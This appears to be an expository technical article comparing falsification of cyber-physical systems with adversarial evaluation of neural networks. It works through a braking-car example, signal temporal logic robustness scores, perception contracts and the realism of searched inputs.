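# Testing machine learning components with methods from control systems: falsification, adversarial evaluation and the limits of the analogy

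## Two searches for failure and the argument that joins them

Falsification tests machines controlled by software, such as cars that brake automatically or aircraft that avoid each other. The tester specifies precisely what the machine must never do, then searches in a simulator for conditions that make it do so. Adversarial evaluation tests neural networks, which are learned programs used for tasks such as recognising objects in camera images. The tester searches for inputs, usually slightly altered versions of ordinary ones, that cause the network to give a wrong answer.

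Control engineers developed falsification, and machine learning researchers developed adversarial evaluation. Since about 2017 the two fields have borrowed methods from each other, partly because new vehicles and robots contain neural networks and partly because the two searches have the same mathematical form. That shared form is easy to show. It is harder to establish whether a finding in one field carries over to the other, because that depends on assumptions about roads, cameras and other drivers that are not part of the mathematics.

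### Controllers, loops and learned modules

In a cyber-physical system, software controls physical equipment over time. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give robots, cars, aircraft and planetary rovers as examples. NIST, the US standards institute, also includes traffic management, manufacturing and energy supply in its glossary entry *cyber-physical systems CPS*.

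The controller is the part of such a system that decides what the equipment does next. In a heated house, a sensor measures the room temperature, the controller compares it with the thermostat setting, and the furnace (the actuator) warms the room. The sensor then measures the warmer room, and the cycle repeats. Engineers call this a closed loop because the system's actions change what it observes next. Heat leaking through the walls is a disturbance, an outside influence that the controller did not choose. Testers use "disturbance" more broadly, for anything in the surroundings that they are free to vary. Stanford AI Lab's *Black Box Safety Validation* gives sensor noise, the weather and the behaviour of other road users as examples.

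A textbook chapter, Pearson's *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control*, calculates how much feedback helps a car hold its speed on a hill. The cruise control is set to 65 mph, each degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and a 1% uphill grade slows the car by 5 mph. A controller that fixes the throttle in advance and ignores the speedometer lets the car slow to 60 mph on the hill. If the controller instead sets the throttle to ten times the difference between the wanted and measured speeds, the car loses only about 0.05 mph on the same hill, but it runs about 1% slow on the flat. A larger multiplier would shrink both errors, but too large a multiplier can make the loop unstable, as when someone turns up a public-address amplifier until it squeals.

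A feedback loop can absorb an error that looks serious on its own or amplify one that looks harmless, and inspecting a single component can't reveal which will happen. The loop also depends on its sensor measuring the right thing. If a thermostat hangs near a lit fireplace, the heating shuts off and the study stays cold, even though every component is working correctly.

A car has a harder sensing problem than a house because its cameras deliver images, while its controller needs the positions of other cars. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes the usual chain of modules. Perception detects and classifies objects and estimates their positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where those objects will go over the next several seconds. Planning picks a safe and comfortable path, and control turns the path into commands for steering, throttle and brakes. Perception today is normally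 a neural network, and planning increasingly is too. A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from fitting a very large number of weights to examples.

The boundaries between these modules are changing. According to the survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), perception modules may score well on detection measures that are only weakly related to planning, and "end-to-end" designs arose in response. Engineers train the parts of such a design together to optimise the final driving behaviour. The robotaxi company Waymo (2026) describes a system that combines fast sensor fusion for real-time control with slower reasoning by a model that handles both images and text. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), one of its vice presidents warns that competitors' growing reliance on single end-to-end systems is risky, though Waymo has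 a commercial interest in that view. The choice of architecture matters for testing because a tester can feed images to a separate perception module and check its answers, while a single network that maps images to steering may not produce any such answers.

Testers mostly treat the system as a black box, meaning they run it and observe its behavior without using its internals. The internals may be secret, or they may be available but unhelpful. Corso and colleagues point out that some methods can prove properties of small networks from their weights, but networks with millions or billions of weights are generally too large for these methods. Testers therefore run the system many times, mostly in simulation because failures on a real road can hurt people. Waymo, announcing a new simulator in 2026, wrote of billions of miles in virtual worlds. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving*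 (2025) describes a closed-loop simulator paired with a "Critic" that evaluates the driving. The same foundation model underlies the driver, the simulator and the critic, so in principle an error common to all three could go unnoticed.

### The three validation tasks

Corso and colleagues define the testing problem with four symbols. The disturbances over a whole run, one for each time step, form a trajectory x. The simulator, with the system under test inside it, is a function f that turns x into a run f(x), the sequence of states of the car and its surroundings. The specification ψ is the exact requirement, and f(x) ∉ ψ means that the run violates it. The probability density of x in real use is p(x), which engineers estimate from data or expert knowledge. Corso and colleagues use these symbols to define three tasks.

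- Falsification: find any x such that f(x) ∉ ψ. Such an x, with its run, is a counterexample.
- Most-likely failure analysis: among all x with f(x) ∉ ψ, find the one that maximises p(x).
- Failure probability estimation: compute P_fail = E[1{f(x) ∉ ψ}]. The term in square brackets is 1 for a run that fails and 0 for one that does not, and E is the average over disturbances drawn from p.

Falsification does not require p. An engineer looking for bugs can start with only a simulator and a list of permitted disturbances. The results of the other two tasks can only be as good as p, and the third task matters most for acceptance and certification.

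None of the three proves that a system is safe. If a long search of a black box finds no failure, the most we can gain is confidence that grows with the number of runs.

When failures are rare, randomly chosen disturbances almost never cause one. Testers therefore give each run a safety score c(x) and search for the disturbance x that minimizes it. They define the score so that it falls below a threshold, usually zero, exactly when the run violates the specification. For collisions, they commonly use the miss distance, which is the gap at the point of closest approach. For more complicated requirements, they write formulas in temporal logic, a language for statements about time, and a computer calculates the score from those formulas.

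### A braking car

A car travels at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle 30 m ahead. It can brake at 5 m/s². Its stopping distance is the speed squared over twice the deceleration, 225/10 = 22.5 m, so a car that brakes at once stops with 7.5 m to spare. If it reacts only after t seconds, it covers another 15t metres first, and the remaining gap is

7.5 − 15t metres.

The specification is that the car never hits the obstacle, the disturbance is the delay t, and the score is the gap. With a delay of 0.2 s, the gap is 4.5 m. At 0.5 s the gap is zero, and any longer delay is a counterexample. At 0.6 s the gap is −1.5 m, so the car would have needed another 1.5 m to stop, and it hits the obstacle at about 3.9 m/s.

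Falsification ends once the tester tries a delay above 0.5 s. The other two tasks, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure, also require knowing how common the various delays are. Suppose delays follow an exponential distribution, in which longer delays are always rarer, with an average of 0.1 s. The most likely failure is then a delay just above 0.5 s, and the probability of failure is e^(−5), about 1 in 150 encounters with an obstacle. If the average delay is 0.05 s instead, the probability drops to e^(−10), about 1 in 22,000. The counterexamples are the same in both cases, so a tester with a complete list of them still could not tell which probability applies.

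Now suppose the delay comes from the perception module. The camera takes 20 frames a second, and the car starts to brake at the first frame in which the network detects the obstacle. If the network misses the obstacle for k frames in a row, the delay is k/20 s, and the car travels 0.75 m further before braking for each missed frame. Ten missed frames use up the whole margin, and with an eleventh the car hits the obstacle.

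Previously, the tester only had to search over the delay, a single number between zero and a few seconds. Now the tester has to search for whatever causes the delay by making a network overlook an obstacle in eleven successive images, such as low sun, an odd paint job or perhaps a sticker that somebody put there on purpose. Each image has hundreds of thousands of pixels. Machine learning researchers had already been searching for pixel values that fool a network, for their own reasons.

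### Adversarial examples and the common form

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a network errs on it. Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018), in *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, write the search for one as an optimisation problem. Given an input x and a network F, find the change δ that solves

minimise μ(δ) subject to F(x + δ) ∈ T.

Here μ measures the size of the change, and T is the set of labels the attacker would accept. If T contains every label except the original, any misclassification counts as a success. If T contains a single label, the attack succeeds only when the classifier outputs that label, for instance "yield sign" for a picture of a stop sign.

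There is a second version of the problem, and Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, put the two side by side. Instead of looking for the smallest change that causes an error, one fixes the largest change allowed, α, and makes the network as wrong as possible within that limit. Let m be the network's score for the correct label minus its highest score for any other label. The task is then to

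minimise m(x + δ) over all δ with μ(δ) ≤ α,

and if the minimum lies below zero, x + δ is an adversarial example. (The paper speaks of maximising a loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. Minimising a margin does the same job with the sign reversed.)

A simplified example shows how small changes can cause a failure. Suppose an obstacle detector multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of either +0.02 or −0.02 and reports an obstacle when the sum is above zero. A frame with an obstacle in it scores 1.5. If every pixel value then shifts by 0.01, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white, down where the weight is positive and up where it is negative, each shift lowers the total by only 0.0002. Together they lower it by 2, to −0.5, and the detector reports a clear road, although a person comparing the two frames would struggle to see a difference. Random shifts of the same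 size would mostly cancel out and typically move the total by about 0.02, so ordinary sensor noise would practically never produce this failure, but a directed search finds it at once.

Like the braking car problem, this one involves a set of permitted inputs, a score that falls below zero when something has gone wrong, and a search for the input with the lowest score.

| | Falsification of a cyber-physical system | Adversarial evaluation of a network |
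|---|---|---|
| System | A vehicle in a simulated closed loop | A network on its own |
| Input | Disturbances over time, such as a reaction delay | A change to one input, such as an image |
| Requirement | The specification: the car never hits the obstacle | The answer stays correct for every change up to size α |
| Score | The remaining gap in metres | The margin of the correct label |
| Search | Over permitted disturbances, usually from trial runs alone | Over permitted changes, often with the weights in hand |
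| Result | A counterexample | An adversarial example |

Dreossi and colleagues make the same pairing in the terms of formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. They treat the network as the system and the attacker as the environment. The specification is adversarial robustness, the network's resistance to small changes in its input. Their aim was partly to organize a literature that had no agreed definition of adversarial robustness, and their scheme was general enough to describe a range of published attacks.

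Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use adversarial attacks on neural networks to search for failures in cyber-physical systems. They record simulated runs of a system and train a neural network to predict its state from the starting state, the input signal and the elapsed time. Then they attack that network with existing algorithms designed to fool networks with small changes. If an input drives the network's predicted state into the unsafe region, they run it on the original system. If the system doesn't fail, they exclude that candidate and search again. The mathematics carries over, and their tool found counterexamples that are hard to find. But the attack can yield only candidates, because the network may predict the system's behavior incorrectly, so each one has to be checked on the system itself.

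*Algorithms for Validation*, a later textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, reflects this resemblance by bringing techniques such as falsification and the estimation of failure probabilities from several fields into one framework.

The two columns of the table still differ in ways that the shared formula doesn't show. An adversarial example is always defined relative to a starting image whose correct label is known, and the requirement is that nearby images get the same label. The braking requirement has no such reference point, since a delay of 0.6 s is too long whatever the delay was in earlier runs. A disturbance to a vehicle also unfolds over time while the car responds, whereas the network in the right-hand column produces a single output. Finally, the "adversary" in control testing is a metaphor for the tester's own search program, but in machine learning it may be a person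 with a motive, and then an input's rarity under ordinary conditions doesn't make it safe to ignore.

### The argument and its eight premises

Someone who tests learned components with these methods usually hopes for more than a collection of odd inputs. The hope is that the search will turn up the dangerous failures, show how dangerous they are and lead to their removal. Spelled out, that argument has eight premises:

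1. Testers can state what counts as a failure and can score how near a run comes to it.
2. The inputs that the tester searches could occur in actual use.
3. The same search methods work for control systems and for networks.
4. A component error is a system failure.
5. A component without large errors makes a safe system.
6. Testers can treat other road users, or other players in a game, as free disturbances.
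7. Search results tell us how often failure will occur.
8. Engineers can repair a failure once they have found it.

The sections that follow examine them in this order.

Few people would accept all eight as stated, and not every user needs them all. An engineer who wants one real bug to fix doesn't need an estimate of how often it occurs, but a regulator deciding whether to license a fleet does. On the link between component errors and system failures, Dreossi and colleagues objected in 2018 that not every adversarial example need have a harmful consequence for a self-driving car, and argued that the search should take the specification of the whole vehicle into account.

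The braking car example shows that a component error need not cause a system failure. One missed frame is a component error, but it uses only 0.75 m of the 7.5 m margin, and the car still stops well short of the obstacle even after five missed frames. The car can also crash when the network makes no errors. If rain limits braking to 3.5 m/s², the stopping distance is 32.1 m, so the car hits an obstacle 30 m away even if the network detects it in the first frame.

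## Stating and scoring a failure

In the braking car example, the remaining gap both defined a crash and measured how close a run came to one. Most vehicle requirements are more complex. A car may have to stop within a set time after an event, or stay below one limit until something else has happened. A tester who wants a computer to check thousands of runs has to state such requirements unambiguously. Engineers have a good way to do this for quantities such as distance and speed, but not for the contents of a camera image.

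### Signal temporal logic

The usual language is signal temporal logic, or STL, which Maler and Nickovic introduced in 2004, according to the review *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026). A signal is a quantity recorded over time, such as the distance to the car ahead. The smallest formula is a predicate, a comparison that is true or false at each moment, for instance "distance ≥ 5 m". The words "not", "and" and "or" combine predicates, and three operators add time:

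- always[a,b] φ: φ holds at every moment between a and b seconds from now.
- eventually[a,b] φ: φ holds at one or more moments in that interval.
- φ until[a,b] ψ: ψ becomes true at some moment in that interval, and φ holds up to then.

Corso and colleagues give two example formulas. "Eventually[0,100] (distance to goal < 10 ft)" requires a vehicle to arrive within 100 seconds. "Always not (horizontal separation < 500 ft and vertical separation < 100 ft)" rules out a near mid-air collision between two aircraft. The time bound in the first formula means that 100 seconds of simulation is enough to check it. Without the bound, no recorded run could violate the formula, because the vehicle might still arrive later.

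### The robustness value

Donzé and Maler added a score in 2010. The robustness value ρ tells by how much a run satisfies a formula (positive) or violates it (negative), and a computer builds it up from the parts of the formula. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Robustness in Cyber-Physical Systems*, write the rules out in full. In slightly simplified notation, at time t:

- predicate "x ≥ c": ρ = x(t) − c
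- not φ: −ρ(φ, t)
- φ and ψ: the smaller of ρ(φ, t) and ρ(ψ, t)
- φ or ψ: the larger of the two
- always[a,b] φ: the minimum of ρ(φ, t′) for t′ from t + a to t + b
- eventually[a,b] φ: the maximum over the same interval
- φ until[a,b] ψ: for each t₁ from t + a to t + b, take the smaller of ρ(ψ, t₁) and the minimum of ρ(φ, ·) from t to t₁; the value is the largest of these results.

A requirement might be that "the distance is always at least 5 m". If a run has measured distances of 12, 8, 5.5 and 7 m, subtracting 5 m from each gives margins of 7, 3, 0.5 and 2 m. The smallest margin is 0.5 m, so the run passes by 0.5 m. A run with distances of 12, 7 and 4 m has margins of 7, 2 and −1 m, so it fails by 1 m.

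"Until" is a little harder to score. Suppose a car must stay below 5 m/s until a pedestrian is clear of the crossing, which has to happen within 3 s. At one-second intervals the car's speed is 3, 4, 4.5 and 8 m/s, so its margins below the limit are 2, 1, 0.5 and −3 m/s. The pedestrian's distance beyond the kerb is −2, −1, 0.8 and 1.5 m. At the third reading the pedestrian is clear by 0.8 m and the car's smallest margin so far is 0.5 m/s, so that moment scores 0.5, the smaller of the two values. The other three moments score −2, −1 and −3. The run takes the largest score, 0.5, and passes because it is positive. The car's later speed of 8 m/s doesn't fail the run because the pedestrian was already clear.

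A positive value guarantees that the run satisfies the formula, and a negative value guarantees that it does not. Zero is inconclusive, as *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) notes. The same paper calls this minimum-and-maximum version the most common one in testing and monitoring. The size of the value indicates how much error the verdict can tolerate. In the passing run, no error of less than 0.5 m in the recorded distances could change the verdict. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022), adapting a theorem by Fainekos and Pappas, shows that the true tolerance is never smaller than the size of the value, but for more complicated formulas it may be larger. For example, "speed above 10 or speed below 20" is true at any speed, so no error could change the verdict, but at a speed of 15 its value is only 5.

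(The name is unlucky. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues call the number an "STL satisfaction value" instead, because they need "robustness" for the range of changes in a system that its controller can tolerate. Adversarial robustness is a third thing again.)

### What the minimum hides

A minimum depends on only one moment. In the passing run above, changing the second distance from 8 m to 20 m would leave the value at 0.5. A car whose distance drops to 4 m for an instant scores −1, the same as one that stays at 4 m for a minute. Mehdipour, Vasile and Belta (2019), in *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that this also gives a search little information, since improving any other part of the run doesn't change the score.

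Their remedy is to score a run that breaks an "always" requirement by its average over time, with positive values counted as zero. Without their rescaling to the range from −1 to 1, distances of 12, 7 and 4 m score −1/3, and distances of 12, 4, 4 and 4 m score −3/4, whereas the minimum gives −1 for both. For runs that pass, they use a geometric mean, so a single near miss still lowers the score sharply. The score always has the same sign as the ordinary value.

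They tried this on a simulated automatic transmission that had to keep the engine at or below 4,000 rpm and the car's speed at or below 100 for 30 seconds, with the throttle as the disturbance. Minimising the ordinary value led to a run whose score depended only on the engine speed, although the car was also above its speed limit after 20 seconds. On this one model, minimising the average led to a more severe violation, but the search needed 56 evaluations to find its first failure, compared with 35 for the ordinary value.

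Another remedy replaces the minimum with a smooth function, so that a search can follow its slope. The standard choice for numbers r₁ to rₙ is −ln(e^(−r₁) + … + e^(−rₙ)), which is close to the smallest number when the others are much larger. Mehdipour and colleagues object that with such approximations, the sign of the score no longer reliably shows whether a run passed. For example, a car that stays 5.5 m away for four readings has 0.5 m to spare each time, but its smooth score is 0.5 − ln 4, about −0.89, so a run that passes looks like a failure. Sharper versions of the function reduce this error, but they bring back the abrupt changes that the smoothing was meant to remove.

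Any score can miss a failure if the simulator takes readings too far apart. A robot can be clear of an obstacle at two successive readings and pass through it in between. In one of Mehdipour and colleagues' examples, a brief overshoot would not show up in a recording made at fewer than 15 readings a second.

### Requirements in different units

Suppose the engine runs at 3,900 rpm against a limit of 4,000 and the car travels at 60 km/h against a limit of 100. The margins are 100 for the engine and 40 for the car. The robustness value of "both limits hold" is the smaller margin, 40, so a search that tries to lower it will raise the car's speed, even though the engine is within 2.5% of its limit. If the tester changes only the unit of engine speed, to thousands of rpm, the engine's margin becomes 0.1 and the search will raise the engine speed instead.

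Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, measured how much the choice of units affects the search. They gave Breach, an existing falsification tool, a requirement that combined a speed limit with an engine limit of 4,780 rpm. It found a counterexample in 11.2 of 30 trials on average. When they multiplied the speed and its limit by ten, which leaves the requirement equally strict, it succeeded in 0.4 of 30. When they divided both by a hundred, it succeeded in 29.6. The speed limit was evidently easier to break than the engine limit, and the choice of unit determined whether the search ever targeted it.

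Their own method never compares the two numbers. It treats the two requirements like two slot machines with unknown payouts (a "multi-armed bandit" problem) and picks one to try to violate in each round. The reward is the fraction by which the search has so far reduced that requirement's own value, so the unit cancels out. An "or" fails only when both parts are false at the same moment, so the method scores one part only at the moments when the other is already false. On the rescaled versions of the speed and engine requirement, it succeeded in about 28 or 29 of 30 trials, whatever the scale. It requires a formula that splits into two such parts.

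Dividing each quantity by its range is simpler, but Corso and colleagues note that the tester may not know the ranges in advance. One can also rank the requirements, so that a lower-ranked requirement counts only where the higher ones leave a choice. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) does this for planning a vehicle's path. Ranking works when one requirement clearly comes first, as avoiding a collision comes before obeying the speed limit, but it doesn't help when neither does.

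For physical quantities, the first premise mostly holds. A formula determines which runs fail, and every score with the right sign gives the same failures. The worst failure and the first one the search reaches depend on the choice of score, which the formula does not specify.

### The margin of a classifier

For a network, the counterpart of the robustness value is the margin from the previous section. If a network gives an image of a pedestrian 4.1 for "pedestrian", 3.6 for "cyclist" and 1.0 for "empty road", the margin is 4.1 − 3.6 = 0.5. Like the robustness value, the margin is negative exactly when there is a failure, apart from ties at zero, and a search can use it to measure progress towards one. It also has the same limitation, since it ignores every rival label except the highest-scoring one.

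But while a robustness value of 0.5 m is the amount by which the distances may change, an engineer can't work out from a margin of 0.5 alone how much the image may change. The obstacle detector of the previous section gave its frame a score of 1.5, and every pixel must shift by 0.0075 to bring that score to zero. If an engineer multiplies all the weights by ten, the score rises to 15, but every answer stays the same and the shift that defeats the detector is still 0.0075.

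The margin measures the network's confidence. An attack by Carlini and Wagner, which Dreossi and colleagues describe, uses nearly the same difference of scores and adds a confidence setting. Raising this setting makes the search look for images that the network misclassifies with high confidence. Such an image is not necessarily more dangerous. In the braking example, a single frame with a margin of −20 does no harm, but eleven successive frames with margins of −0.1 cause a crash.

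The robustness value doesn't measure harm either. A car four metres behind a lorry scores −1 both in a traffic jam and on a motorway. The engineer can fix this by writing a better formula, such as one that requires a larger distance at higher speeds. The engineer can't add the car's speed to the margin by rewriting it, because the network's scores for one image don't contain the speed.

A further difference, which causes most of the difficulty, is that the tester must already know the correct label to compute a margin. The simulator, by contrast, can compute the distance between two cars without querying the system under test.

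### Nobody can write down "pedestrian"

Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, asks, "How do you specify 'a car'?" A formula for it would have to sort every possible image into those that contain a car and those that don't. There are 256^1,800,000 possible colour images of 1,000 by 600 pixels. Anyone who could write such a formula would have a perfect detector and no reason to train a network. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still calls writing formal specifications over learned representations an open challenge.

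Testers therefore use substitutes as their oracle, the procedure for deciding whether a test was passed. The oldest is a human label. Someone marks the pedestrians in an image, and the network's output has to match. This works well for a person in plain view but badly for a sleeve showing behind a parked van, which two careful people may label differently without either being wrong. Labels also exist only for images that somebody has looked at, and an automatic search produces thousands of new ones.

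Adversarial testing gets around the second problem by assuming that the old label still applies if the change is small enough. This is usually true. But suppose a pedestrian in fog differs from the background by less than 0.01 in every pixel, and the search can change each pixel by up to 0.01. The search can then erase the pedestrian completely, and the test would count the network's failure to detect a pedestrian who is no longer in the picture as an error. The assumption also doesn't cover large changes that leave the label correct, such as turning day into night, which changes nearly every pixel but leaves the pedestrian in the same place.

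Metamorphic testing doesn't need labels. The tester changes an input in a way that has a known effect on the correct output, then checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. If the tester mirrors an image, the detected pedestrians should move to the mirrored positions. If the tester darkens the sky, the steering angle should stay about the same. Seshia calls one family of these relations "semantic robustness". It requires the network's outputs for images x and x′ to be close whenever a renderer produced the images from equivalent scenes. These requirements compare two runs, so an ordinary STL formula, which is evaluated on one run, cannot express them.

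The relation has to be true, though, and that can be hard to guarantee. Mirroring a street scene puts the traffic on the wrong side of the road and turns a "keep left" arrow into "keep right", so a network that picks a lane should not simply mirror its answer. Relations of this kind also cannot catch an error that is consistent across both images, so a detector that misses the same pedestrian in the original and in the mirror image passes the test.

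In a simulator, the tester can compare the network's output with the simulator's own list of objects. The list gives a pedestrian's exact position even when a van hides him completely from the camera. The tester therefore has to decide how much of a person must be visible, perhaps a tenth or a third, before a miss counts as an error. This is again a human judgement, but the same threshold applies to every scene. If a bus carries a life-size photograph of a person, the list has a bus and no pedestrian. Braking for the photograph then counts as an error, though many engineers might prefer a car that slows down.

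All four are useful and testers often combine them, but each leaves out cases that matter on a road.

### Starting from the whole vehicle

Seshia proposes writing the specification for the whole system instead of the learned component. For an automatic braking system, Dreossi and colleagues require that the distance between the car and an obstacle always be at least 2 m. The formula uses only the positions of the car and the obstacle, not images, labels or networks, so an engineer can write it without defining a pedestrian, and a simulator can score it like any other STL formula.

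The network's errors then matter only if they lead to a violation of that formula. Roughly, Dreossi and colleagues identify the situations where a wrong answer from the detector could determine whether a run is safe, and look for errors only there (a later section describes the procedure). In Seshia's braking example, the search found several misclassified images. One was harmless because of where the other car was, but another was a real hazard.

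The braking car in the previous section can tolerate at most ten missed frames in a row. In STL, the requirement on its detector is therefore "eventually[0,0.5] detected", counting from the moment the obstacle comes within 30 m. This replaces the vague demand that the network should recognise obstacles with a requirement that a tester can check, and the car's brakes determine its time limit.

This reduces the problem of labels but doesn't remove it. Somebody still has to know that there was an obstacle to tell whether the detector missed it. Dreossi and colleagues concede that every search for component errors has an "implicit notion of 'misclassification'", and they rely on images whose labels are easy to infer, which is reasonable for a simulated car in the middle of a simulated road. The sleeve behind the van is still as hard to label, though the tester may now be able to show that it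 doesn't matter.

### A requirement for the module itself

The more serious objection is that manufacturers don't build a detector for just one car. If the same detector goes into a van that brakes at 4 m/s² instead of 5, the van needs 28.1 m to stop from 15 m/s. That leaves 1.9 m, so the van hits the obstacle after three missed frames, while a requirement derived from the car allows ten. A supplier who sells the detector for both vehicles has to test it before knowing every vehicle that will carry it, and again after each update. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) makes the general point that engineers need specifications of single modules for unit tests and modular design, and that learned modules come without them.

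The lack of stable requirements seems to be a problem in industry. *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development* (2026) draws on interviews with practitioners to describe requirements that shift as user expectations and data change, and a "compatibility drift" between platforms and suppliers as hardware and software develop.

Some recent work tries to write the missing requirement directly. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* builds a temporal logic on embeddings, the lists of numbers a network uses to represent an image internally. The paper acknowledges that, because the network learns these numbers from data, two situations the requirement has to distinguish may have similar embeddings.

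Contracts are a more promising route, to my mind because they keep the physical quantities of STL.

*ScenicProver* (2025) gives each component of a car, including perception, a contract. Together, the contracts must imply the requirement on the whole car. For example, the measured distance is accurate enough, so the car brakes, which slows it enough to avoid hitting the car ahead. If the implication isn't obvious, the engineer may have to supply a proof that a computer can check.

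Miao and colleagues use a "perception contract", which assigns to each true state of the vehicle a set of acceptable readings. For a lead car 30 m away, the acceptable readings might run from 28 to 31 m. The contract has to meet two conditions. Conformance means that the real module's reading always falls within the acceptable set, in every environment on a given list. Correctness means that the controller keeps the vehicle safe whichever acceptable reading it receives. Separating the two partly answers the objection about suppliers. A supplier could test conformance once, and the makers of the car and the van could each check correctness for their own brakes. If the van fails the check, it needs a tighter contract, and the supplier has to test the detector against that.

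Conformance is the weak half, because engineers can only check it on samples of images. Miao and colleagues tested a version of the idea on simulated cruise control in different weather. Their program works out which true states could have produced the detector's reading and lets the controller act on the riskiest. Of 45 scenarios in which the original system broke its safety requirement, the corrected one stayed safe in 33, and drives in the corrected scenarios took 2.8% longer on average. They attribute the other 12 failures to states that their learned contract did not cover. The method also depends on experts listing the right environments, since testing a contract in rain and fog does not show that it holds in low sun.

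## What the tester varies: signals, scenes and pixels

A counterexample is useful only if the disturbance in it could happen. An engineer can easily judge whether a reaction delay of 0.6 s is realistic. Images are harder to judge, because a search over pixels can produce pictures that no camera would take.

A camera image gives the tester far more values to vary than a control signal does. Khandait et al. (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025*, the report on a yearly competition between falsification tools, list a run of 33 s in steps of 0.01 s for the simulated automatic transmission. With throttle and brake as inputs, each run has about 6,600 input values, but testers don't search over all of them. Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*, describe the throttle with seven numbers between 0 and 100 and the brake with three between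 0 and 325. If each of these ten numbers could take 256 levels, there would be about 10^24 possible runs, a 25-digit number. A single colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels has 1.8 million values, so with 256 levels per value, the number of possible images has about 4.3 million digits. Ten seconds of driving at 20 frames a second has 360 million values.

### A few control points

The seven throttle values are control points, the values of the signal at fixed times. The tester also needs a rule for filling in the signal between them. The simplest rule holds each value until the next point, and others connect the points with straight lines or smooth curves. Before the search starts, the tester therefore chooses the number of points, the range of values and the rule.

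These choices exclude some failures from the search. Seven constant segments in a 50 s run last about 7.1 s each, so no input can include a two-second press of the throttle. If only a short press breaks the requirement, the search can't find the failure.

Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017), in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, give a toy example. A system copies its input to its output for one second. It breaks its requirement only if the signal stays between 0 and 0.2 until 0.51 s and between 0.8 and 1 from 0.55 s onwards, so a counterexample has to jump in the 0.04 s between. With ten equal segments, the nearest possible jumps are at 0.5 and 0.6 s, and the search space contains no counterexample at all. Eleven is the smallest number of equal segments that works, with a jump at 6/11, or 0.545 s. (Silvetti and colleagues give the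 minimum as nine, but the nearest jump is then at 5/9, or 0.556 s, slightly too late.)

Their remedy is to let the search choose both the times and the values of the control points. The toy system then needs only three numbers: a low value, a high value and the time of the jump. They start with constant signals and gradually add points. Each new point adds two numbers to the search instead of one, so a signal with many points soon becomes harder to search than one with fixed times.

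How much this matters in practice depends on the system. Ghazal and colleagues defend constant segments by citing the 2019 competition, where tools performed about equally well with constant segments and with more general signals. That result supports using constant segments on models like the competition's, but a tester with a new system doesn't know in advance whether triggering its failures requires a short press.

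The choice of control points can also rely on knowing the answer in advance. A tester who knows that the toy system fails after a jump at 0.53 s can put a control point there and "find" the failure at once. *ARCH-COMP 2019* (Ernst et al., 2019) describes two sets of rules that deal with this. In one, participants choose the form of the signals but must justify it from the problem's specification, without using knowledge of the solutions. In the other, the organisers fix the form, for instance as a given number of equally spaced points. *ARCH-COMP 2026* (Khandait et al., 2026) still uses both.

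Limiting the range of each signal is not always enough to keep the inputs realistic. Full throttle and full brake are both possible, but an engineer learns little about the car from a requirement that fails only when a driver holds both pedals down for half a minute. *Constraining Counterexamples in Hybrid System Falsification* (2020) calls a falsifying input useless if it breaks constraints on how signals combine, and mentions only one earlier explicit attempt to take such constraints into account. An engineer can write "never both pedals above half" as an ordinary formula about two numbers, but can't do the same for the constraint that an image must look like a street.

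### Three ways to vary an image

The adversarial attacks described earlier change pixels within a norm bound, a limit on the size of the change. A camera stores each of the 1.8 million values as one of 256 levels. If no value may move by more than 0.01 on the scale from 0 to 1, each can move by up to two levels in either direction, which leaves five options per value. The number of permitted images still has about 1.26 million digits. Nearly all of these images look exactly like the original, so the tester can keep the original label, except in cases such as the pedestrian in fog.

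Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that changes of this kind rarely arise in the field unless the camera malfunctions, and consider them more relevant to security than to ordinary testing. An attacker would need access to the data between the camera and the network. The bound also excludes common changes. If the camera turns slightly and the image shifts one pixel sideways, the values along every sharp edge change by far more than 0.01.

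An attacker without access to the data can put something in front of the camera, such as a sticker on a sign. In the optimisation problem of Dreossi and colleagues, this corresponds to a mask, which lists the pixels the attacker may not change. In their example, the attacker changes only the pixels of a person's glasses. The changes can be large because they don't have to go unnoticed. The correct label is usually clear, since a stop sign with a sticker on it is still a stop sign as long as enough of it shows.

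A mask alone doesn't guarantee that anybody could make the object. A printer has to reproduce the colours, and the pattern has to work in sun and shade and at changing distances. In the braking example, the network has to miss the obstacle in eleven successive frames, while the car approaches from 30 m to 22.5 m and the sticker becomes a third wider in the image. A pattern that makes the network miss the obstacle in one frame may not do so in the next, so tests on single images can't show whether it would work in all eleven. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) note in *Mind the Gap!* that DeepBillboard, an early attempt to mislead steering networks with roadside billboards, measured the steering error in individual images without a car driving past.

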